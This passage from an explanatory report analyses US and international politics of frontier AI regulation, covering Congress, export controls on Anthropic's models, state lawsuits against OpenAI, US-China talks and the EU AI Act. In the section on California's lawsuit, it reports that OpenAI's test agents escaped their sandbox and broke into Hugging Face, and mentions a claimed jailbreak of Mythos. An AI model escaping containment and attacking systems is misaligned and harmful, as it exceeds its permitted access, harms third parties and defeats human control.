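The Republican-led Congress had not passed the bill by the election.

### Would a mass movement help?

Leicht thinks public anger will do little for frontier safety. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he distinguishes the old argument between safety advocates and people who want faster development from a much larger one about technology, jobs and children. Rising public concern gives safety advocates an advantage in the old argument but also makes it less important. He writes that most of the regulation that strong public attention produces "really does not help frontier risk".

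His reasoning depends on who gives way in a negotiation. Suppose Congress is close to passing a child safety bill, and safety advocates have attached a clause on testing frontier models. A wavering senator offers her vote in exchange for dropping the clause. The children's groups may have waited years for the bill, and they won't risk it to keep tests for bioweapons. Super PACs make this worse because they can't easily defeat a bill that voters like, but they can attack a clause that few voters have heard of.

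Leicht thinks the coalition that defeated the ban on state laws doesn't solve this problem. Its members opposed the ban because it threatened the laws each of them cared about most. A labour union has no similar reason to campaign for frontier testing when Congress could pass a bill about jobs instead. He also notes that many of AI's critics think the technology is a scam, and so are unlikely to demand protection from extremely capable models. He therefore wanted safety advocates and the industry to make a deal before the midterms, trading fairly broad preemption for narrow but strong frontier rules.

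Transformer quotes several people who think this view of the politics is wrong. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, says Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. He doesn't think safety advocates can ever match the industry's money and influence without allies. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, argues that the field has to take "side roads" by appealing to people's worries about their children and data centers, because the quiet approach has been tried and has stalled.

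The article also cites a poll by the research group Seismic in which existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. McCoy can argue from this result that people worried about existential risk need allies, and Leicht can argue that those allies will drop the issue first.

The youth groups' letter about SB 53 is some evidence for McCoy's view, since those groups supported a frontier law without getting much for themselves. But they gave up almost nothing by signing the letter. Leicht's prediction is about what allies do when they have to give something up, and so far no ally has faced that choice in public.

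The FRONTIER Act is harder for Leicht to explain. He had warned that the chances for frontier policy would shrink as AI became more political. Instead, the groups that rejected the June draft got narrower preemption within two months, in a bill that goes further on frontier safety than the deal he had proposed. Waiting seems to have helped them, at least in the text of the bill. He could fairly answer that the improvements came about in much the way he recommends, since two legislators and a few dozen policy experts wrote them while most voters had never heard of the bill.

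The mass movement is still mostly hypothetical. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. Public pressure has helped defeat preemption and has probably increased what its supporters must concede to get a deal, but it has not yet gotten a rule on frontier development through Congress.

### What the new Congress can do

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, has said one of his priorities will be protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centers. Trahan plans to push for independent evaluation of leading models and clearer liability when AI systems cause harm, Claims Journal reports. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) says the party believes the rapid growth of AI development requires action. The trade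 site Broadband Breakfast reported that Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, wants one "mega" bill on data centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy. The Democrats' agenda therefore gives substantial attention to voters' complaints and also includes frontier models.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, so passing any of this may require overriding a veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have 259 and 54 by Aronoff's count, so they would need every Democrat plus 31 House Republicans and 13 Republican senators. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors in the outgoing House. Getting a bill to Trump's desk also normally requires six Republican senators to vote to end debate. Scrapping the 60-vote rule would remove that requirement, but Trump could still veto the bill.

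Democrats could write a bill that Trump is willing to sign. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes this because the threat of a veto should push Congress towards light-touch rules. A safety advocate could accept such rules for some frontier measures, since the three state laws are fairly light too, but the bill would probably have to preempt state laws. Trump seems much less likely to sign Dario Amodei's November proposals into law, which include government power to block risky training.

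Congress can do several things without the president. Its committees can make executives testify under oath, as Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has already demanded. In October, Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five AI companies to describe their security practices and report cases where their tools had done things the designers didn't intend. The companies could ignore a letter from the minority party, but a committee chair can follow up with a subpoena. Hearings can produce the evidence and publicity that a later bill needs, though they can't make a company change how it trains a model. Franzen adds that the new majority can use spending negotiations and block Trump's nominees.

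Stopping a bill is easier still, because a majority in either chamber can block preemption. The state frontier laws are therefore fairly safe from Congress until January 2029, unless Democrats trade them away. However, the administration can challenge them in court. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms, although a federal standard has become possible.

Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James, thinks a new law is more likely than people expect. He says a crisis could turn enough Republicans against the president, or Democrats could put AI rules into a bill that Congress has to pass every year. Trump vetoed one such bill, the annual defence bill, in December 2020, partly because it left a legal protection for internet companies in place. Members of both parties wanted the bill enough to defy him, and Congress overrode the veto by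 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. A rule on testing frontier models could become law the same way if its supporters kept it in the bill while party leaders were collecting Republican votes, which is when Leicht expects such clauses to be dropped.

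## Ways AI policy is made without voters

In June 2026, the US government restricted a frontier AI developer for reasons other than electoral pressure. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on a Friday afternoon, and that night the company announced that it was cutting off all customers worldwide from its two most advanced models. This is a clear counterexample to the strong claim that only electoral pressure will get frontier AI regulated.

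### The testing order

Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software, and had given access only to selected partners such as banks and large technology companies. Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order in response. It would have let developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing, up to 90 days before release.

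Trump planned to sign the AI executive order on May 21 with technology executives present, but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that develop advanced models. Sacks, a venture capitalist, reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

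The lobbying may not fully explain the outcome, because one of Axios's sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". The industry was also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order, and Semafor reports that OpenAI was also pursuing state-level rules with the White House's permission.

That week, more than 60 of Trump's own supporters, including Steve Bannon, made the opposite case in an open letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before companies release them. The day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

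Trump signed a revised order on June 2, without a ceremony. It gives the government 30 days to review a model, and participation is still voluntary (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The lobbying therefore delayed the order by twelve days and probably helped to cut the review period by two-thirds. Gilens and Page would expect organised interests to have this influence, though here they were also lobbying a president who already agreed with them.

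The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) gives two reasons for the order, the approaching midterms and Mythos. It infers the influence of the midterms from unfavourable polls and Bannon's campaign, which is plausible but indirect. Mythos fits the order's contents better, because the order deals with cybersecurity and leaves out jobs and children, which worry voters more. The test results will also be classified, so voters couldn't use them to judge the president or the companies.

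### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against its use for hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed an export licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version available to its partners.

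American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The requirement therefore covered foreign customers, foreigners living in the country and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed. The company couldn't tell citizens from foreigners among its users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

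An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or found a way around its safeguards. The administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official complained about how Anthropic had responded to the concerns. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

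Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to everyone. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

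The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied mainly on a 2018 law that lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that nobody had used that power before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely doesn't count as exporting it. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it.

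An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but Anthropic chose to negotiate. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them (HSF Kramer, 2026).

There is no sign that fear of voters motivated any of this. Lutnick acted by private letter, and a news article republished by Rep. Liccardo's office noted a week later that the government still hadn't officially explained the decision. An official trying to win votes would have announced it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Just Security mentions speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic after their dispute over military uses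 of AI, but that motive wouldn't be electoral pressure either.

The strong reading is false as stated, because the US government can stop the release of a frontier model without a law, a campaign or much public interest.

The long-run effect is less clear. The controls limited who could use the models but not how Anthropic trained them. They did, however, make the voluntary testing order harder to ignore. On the day of the partial exemption, another developer announced that it was releasing new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler told the committee companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order. A developer can legally decline to submit a model for testing but may have good reason to fear the consequences.

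This arrangement depends heavily on the people in charge. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to all. On the day Trump signed the testing order, Juan Londono of the Cato Institute had warned that officials could use its vague terms against companies they were fighting with, citing Anthropic as an example. An administration could just as easily use those terms to spare a company it liked.

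### Taking OpenAI to court

People who say a product has harmed them can sue its maker without any politician's help, and dozens of private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI. State attorneys general, who enforce state law in court, have also sued the company, but voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, including all ten that sued it between June and November 2026.

Florida sued OpenAI first, in June, asking a court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance and to stop the company from collecting children's data without parental consent, according to the privacy group EPIC. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these suits share lawyers and long identical passages.

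The eight states suing OpenAI rely mainly on consumer protection law, which forbids companies from calling a dangerous product safe. They allege that ChatGPT encourages suicide and violence and gives dangerous medical advice. New Mexico used the same approach against Meta and won $942 million, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users, and it will probably argue that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT writes.

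Some of the claims go beyond chatbots. Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. None of the three state frontier laws contains such a ban. The request may well fail, because a judge who granted it would have to decide what counts as ensuring alignment, and even researchers disagree about that.

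California's suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16, deals most directly with frontier development. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

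The financial penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on how a court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. Counting one violation per incident would bring the penalties for 80 incidents to $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), while counting one per misled customer would bring them to $5 billion if a million customers were misled. Bonta also wants court orders to end the practices, and these orders would matter more for safety. They would bind only OpenAI, but competitors might change their own testing to avoid a similar suit.

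Attorneys general can also get commitments without going to trial. In 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring after the company signed a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups later called the deal inadequate and asked him to revisit it, in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The agreement evidently didn't prevent the Hugging Face hack, over which Bonta is investigating OpenAI.

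These officials may have sued because they feared voters. Six of the eight states in the October group elected an attorney general on November 3, less than three weeks after filing. Iowa's Brenna Bird said that "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans", which sounds like a campaign message. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, so they evidently didn't expect Trump's dislike of AI regulation to make the suits unpopular with their own party.

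But Montana and West Virginia don't elect their attorneys general again until 2028, and Bonta sued thirteen days after California's election, though his investigation was public by September and voters could have given him credit for that. Electoral pressure probably helps explain why so many attorneys general focused mainly on children's safety. It explains less about the suit over the break-in, which few voters seem to have followed.

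### Pressure from inside the companies

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). It asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories had no legal power, but they had some influence over their employers because experienced AI researchers are hard to replace.

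In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, as did Musk. Their staff may have influenced them, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

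Anthropic could adopt the waiting period tomorrow, but it would then build its next model with help from an older one while competitors used their newest. If the companies agreed among themselves to wait, they might break antitrust law. So even a company that sincerely wants to slow down has a reason to ask for a law that binds everyone. Congress would have to pass that law and send it to a president who has resisted a slowdown.

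Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A captured regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. The worry is that the richest developers will help write rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Sacks had already used this objection to keep a licensing system out of the June order.

The cost of outside testing could burden smaller companies more. A $5 million test would take 5% of the revenue of a company earning $100 million, but only 0.05% for one earning $10 billion. Exemptions could prevent this. The state frontier laws spare smaller companies most of their duties, and a federal law could do the same. The waiting period would also affect the leading developers most, because they have the much stronger models that it would delay.

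Anthropic has another selfish reason to want a law, because Lutnick's letter took its best products off the market overnight. In its June statement, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts". Sacks and the investors who agree with him also stand to gain from fewer rules. Bad motives on either side don't show whether the proposed rules would work. A better test is who would choose the evaluators, and whether the regulator could refuse a company that had helped write the law.

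### What incidents change

An incident can lead officials to use powers they already have, or it can alarm the public, who then demand new laws, as in Culpepper's example of *The Jungle*. The AI incidents of 2026 mostly led officials to use existing powers.

Mythos prompted the testing order, and a reported jailbreak prompted Lutnick's letter. In both cases officials acted before any disaster, in response to what a model might let somebody do. The Hugging Face break-in was an actual attack, and it led to California's investigation and suit. Fifteen states also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office. OpenAI responded to the break-in by isolating its tests more thoroughly, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring.

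The break-in has not produced a federal law. It may have given the FRONTIER Act some urgency, but its sponsors had published their draft before the break-in, and Congress didn't pass the bill before the election.

There is little evidence that the break-in alarmed the public. The share of Americans who thought AI was advancing too quickly was about the same in AP-NORC's September poll as in Pew's February one. Comparing the two polls could miss a modest change, but it should have shown a national scare.

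The lack of alarm isn't surprising, because nobody died and Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Voters can much more easily picture the harms in the eight states' suits, which involve suicidal teenagers and mass shootings. If a frontier model were shown to have killed people, the incident might combine the two effects, because officials would have the technical evidence and voters would be angry about the deaths. Even then, Congress might address only that incident unless it had a bill ready.

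### Which routes can do without voters

| Relation to electoral pressure | Cases | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it | Lutnick's letter, private lawsuits | officials or judges can act under existing law |
| Need it, at least in part | employees' letter, Amodei's proposals, suits by attorneys general | Congress must pass a law, or an elected official must keep pursuing the case |
| Work against it | lobbying against the testing order | a few people with access to the president can outweigh majorities in polls |

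Some of these placements are debatable. An attorney general can sue under existing law whatever voters think, but a successor with other priorities could settle the case cheaply or drop it. Amodei's proposals might not need much public pressure if a crisis changed the president's mind. Lobbying can also lead to restrictions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House about Anthropic's safeguards before Lutnick sent his letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said a phone call was not the basis for the decision.

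The June 2 testing order fits none of the three groups well. Mythos would probably have led to some kind of order even in a year without an election. Public opinion may have helped revive the order after Trump shelved it, while lobbying weakened it.

The Commerce Department could go further without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish an export control on all models above a stated level of capability, which would replace private letters with a rule companies could read in advance. If the courts accepted the department's view of remote access, that rule could cover every American frontier developer. But export law governs who receives a technology, so it would be a poor tool for telling a company how to train a model or what to test before using it internally. A federal rule on those things would still need an act of Congress.

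## What other countries expect and what they can do

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and very few of them can vote for the government that regulates most frontier developers. When the US Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to cut off customers worldwide in June 2026, no foreign government had a formal role in the decision or its reversal.

Foreign officials who want rules for frontier AI tend to look to the US government first, since their own parliaments can't order a company in San Francisco to stop a training run. But they know that an American president's promise may last only until the next election.

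### Negotiating with two sides at once

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game. A government bargains with a foreign partner and must also win approval at home, either through a formal vote or informally. Putnam called the deals that would win this approval the government's win-set. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

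Suppose the United States and China are negotiating over how many months every developer must wait before training a much stronger model. China's leaders would accept anything from four to nine months. A majority of the US Senate would accept up to five months, but the longest wait that two-thirds of senators would accept is three. If a simple majority is enough, the two countries can settle on four or five months. If the deal needs two-thirds, they can't agree on a wait, even though both presidents may want to.

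Electoral pressure could change the American win-set. If enough senators feared voters who wanted AI rules, two-thirds of the Senate might accept six months, which would make a deal possible. The limit might fall to one month if they instead feared voters who wanted to beat China. Polls don't show which is more likely, because most Americans say they want both safety rules and an American lead in AI.

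A small win-set also has advantages in bargaining. An American negotiator can say that the Senate would never accept more than three months, and the Chinese side has to guess whether this is true. Putnam distinguished between a government that breaks its word on purpose and one that can't get the deal approved at home. A foreign partner may find it hard to tell the difference, and loses the agreement either way.

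China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but they still need support from the Communist Party, the military and the officials who oversee Chinese AI companies. Outsiders see little of this, so American negotiators may know less about China's win-set than Chinese negotiators know about America's.

Foreign pressure can also strengthen one side of a domestic argument. Putnam's main example is the 1978 summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Each policy had supporters at home who were too weak to win by themselves, and the international deal helped them. Similarly, a Chinese offer to accept matching limits would help Americans who want regulation of frontier AI, because it would weaken the objection that China would overtake the United States.

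### Treaties and the climate precedent

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 can block one when all 100 are present. The 17 least populous states elect 34 senators but have only about 7% of the country's people. Their senators would rarely vote together, since the states include both Vermont and Wyoming, but any treaty on AI would still need support from many senators in both parties.

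Foreign governments saw an example of this in 1997, while they were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, which committed rich countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel proposed a resolution against signing any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits for developed countries without also setting them for developing countries in the same period. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records that the resolution passed 95 to 0, with five senators not voting.

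The resolution wasn't binding, as an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997) on the day of the vote pointed out. Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol the following year but never sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate in 2016 without a Senate vote by treating it as an executive agreement, which a president can make alone. A later president can also withdraw from such an agreement without the Senate. US membership then changed three times in just over five years, as Donald Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

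Senate approval isn't a reliable protection either. In January 2026 Trump announced that the country would also leave the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved and on which the Paris Agreement rests. Presidents have left other treaties without asking the Senate, and the courts have not stopped them. Requiring a two-thirds vote makes it much harder for the United States to join a treaty, but only somewhat harder for a later president to leave it.

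An ordinary federal law could give other countries a better guarantee. Congress could require frontier developers to follow an agreement's terms. A new president couldn't repeal that law without Congress, but could still enforce it weakly.

The climate precedent may be too pessimistic for AI in one respect. In 1997 senators objected that China and other developing countries would have no limits on their emissions. An AI agreement would probably include China from the start, because most frontier developers outside the United States are in China. An agreement between the two countries could therefore meet the first condition of the Byrd-Hagel resolution, that developing countries also accept limits. The second condition, that the agreement not seriously harm the American economy, would be a bigger obstacle to a long pause than to testing and incident reports.

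One treaty specifically on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the Biden administration signed it that day. But signing doesn't make a country a party, and two months later Americans elected a president with no interest in completing the process.

### What the AI summits produced

Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

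The mood had changed by the Paris summit of February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned the other governments that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain refused too, saying the statement wasn't clear enough about global governance and didn't do enough on national security. The statement had no binding rules, so the American refusal didn't prevent any regulation by itself, but it was a sign that other governments shouldn't expect much from Washington for the next four years.

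The United States did sign the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, along with China, Britain and more than 80 other governments and organisations. That declaration was also voluntary, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the summit. After the September talks with China, he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The US government has also asked the G20 group of large economies to leave AI alone.

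Other countries can set up institutions without American consent. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, and the United States voted against it. The panel can tell governments what frontier models can do, but it can't make any company hand over a model.

British and South Korean diplomats may have indirectly helped to shape an American law by getting AI companies to make promises at the Seoul summit that a state legislature could later make binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all made the Seoul commitments, and California's SB 53 later turned voluntary commitments by the same four companies into legal duties. The companies had made similar promises to the White House, though, so the law can't be credited to the summit alone.

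### What the United States and China wrote down

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. In Beijing in May, they discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The September summit in Washington and the November meeting in Shenzhen produced a little more, some of it recorded in both governments' documents and some reported only by an official.

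| Subject | Date | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | September | both governments' written statements |
| Channel for communicating about AI incidents | September | both governments' written statements |
| Exchanging ways to test models before release | November 10 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's prepared remarks, as something he expected |
| AI always under human control | November 19 | China's written account, as Xi's view of what both countries should ensure |
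| Humans involved in military decisions | November 20 | Bessent's television interview |

The Chinese and US statements from September both describe the AI dialogue and the communication channel. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists them together as one of eight items. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also reports that both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but Xinhua's English text continues to call it AI.

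Neither statement defines an incident. Stan reports that before the summit, the US government had proposed alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. It is unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would qualify. In doubtful cases, each government would have a reason to keep quiet, because an alert could reveal what its best models can do.

Bessent made the larger claim the day after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" made with AI. In the same interview he spoke of "major military actions" and of no "major military operation" starting without a human. A single drone that picks its own target would break a promise about "any" decisions but perhaps not one about "major" operations.

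In China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account contains no military pledge and attributes no statement about AI to Trump. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how their understanding on military AI would work.

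An earlier agreement was narrower but clearer. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported a White House statement from November 2024 that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official Chinese summary included the same point, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. But this was a statement between two leaders, and Biden had two months left in office.

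None of these steps needed approval from Congress, which helps explain why the governments could take them. They don't limit what any developer may train. Trump had agreed to the alert channel in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese developers took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen.

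A modest channel may still be worth having. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make relations more durable. Officials who exchange messages every month can form habits that survive a change of president. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, outlasted the Soviet Union. The next chance to agree to more in writing is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

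### Europe's rules for frontier models

The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024 without waiting for the United States to act. The law covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, these companies have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data.

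The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the Act should cover more of the efficiently trained models. The European Commission can also classify a model this way for other reasons, such as its capabilities. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

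A voluntary code of practice explains how a company can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. For models put on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply. After four months of enforcement, it's too early to know whether the Commission would order a leading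 American model off the market.

The Act applies to models that companies put on the market and exempts research and development before that point, which is an important gap for frontier development. If a company trained an extremely capable model and used it only to help its own researchers, the Commission would have a weak legal basis for intervening. Companies that follow the code are expected to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but only for models they will eventually offer in Europe.

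Europe's governments can change their minds too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, by up to sixteen months. The proposal didn't delay the duties for frontier models, but it followed heavy lobbying by companies and complaints from Washington, so an American official might reasonably expect more pressure to lead to more delays.

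South Korea has also passed a law that sets safety duties for very large models. It took effect in January 2026, and its largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer.

### Does Europe set the rules for everyone?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the EU's influence on companies and laws elsewhere the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article, and then wrote a book about it, *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Companies sometimes adopt a European rule worldwide because that is cheaper than making two versions of a product, and other governments sometimes copy the rule into their own law. Her examples include chemical safety and data protection.

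Bradford lists five conditions for the first kind of influence: a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, strict standards, customers that companies can't avoid by moving, and a product that is costly to divide into versions. Frontier AI fits most of them fairly well. The EU has about 450 million people, and an American developer can't escape the AI Act by moving, because the duties apply to developers that offer their models to Europeans. But the Commission has to compete with developers for people who know how to evaluate their models.

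The last condition is the difficult one. Companies train a frontier model once and sell it everywhere, so a European rule that changed the training would affect users in every country. Safety tests work the same way, because the results of a test done for the Commission apply wherever the model is sold. But a company can easily offer the finished model in some countries and not others. In 2024 Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models that process images excluded people and companies based in the EU, which gave users elsewhere no added protection.

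A company may also change its product only where it has to. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there in the spring of 2023. OpenAI restored the service after about four weeks, with an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their personal data. The authority got these changes without help from the US government, but some of them applied only in Italy.

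In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected parts of the AI Act to have both kinds of influence. They wrote before the rules for general-purpose models were final. The American state laws resemble the European code in requiring safety frameworks. But both largely mirrored what the industry already did, so the resemblance may exist because legislators on both sides of the Atlantic started from the same company documents.

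The US government can also retaliate against European enforcement. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States. Putnam's model applies to Europe as well. German carmakers that fear tariffs have good reason to ask their own government for a more lenient AI policy, and the Commission needs the member states' support.

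### Leverage over chips

The Netherlands and Taiwan have some leverage over American developers through ASML and TSMC. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines required for the most advanced chips. South Korea has some leverage too, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that goes with those chips. In principle, any of these governments could demand safety rules in exchange for continued supplies.

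They would find this hard in practice. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's machines, those already in Taiwan would keep producing chips for some time. The US government could also retaliate by stopping production of the machines, because ASML makes their light source, a crucial part, in San Diego. Taiwan depends on American weapons and support against China, so it would be taking an enormous risk. So far Washington has been the one using this leverage. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, largely at American request.

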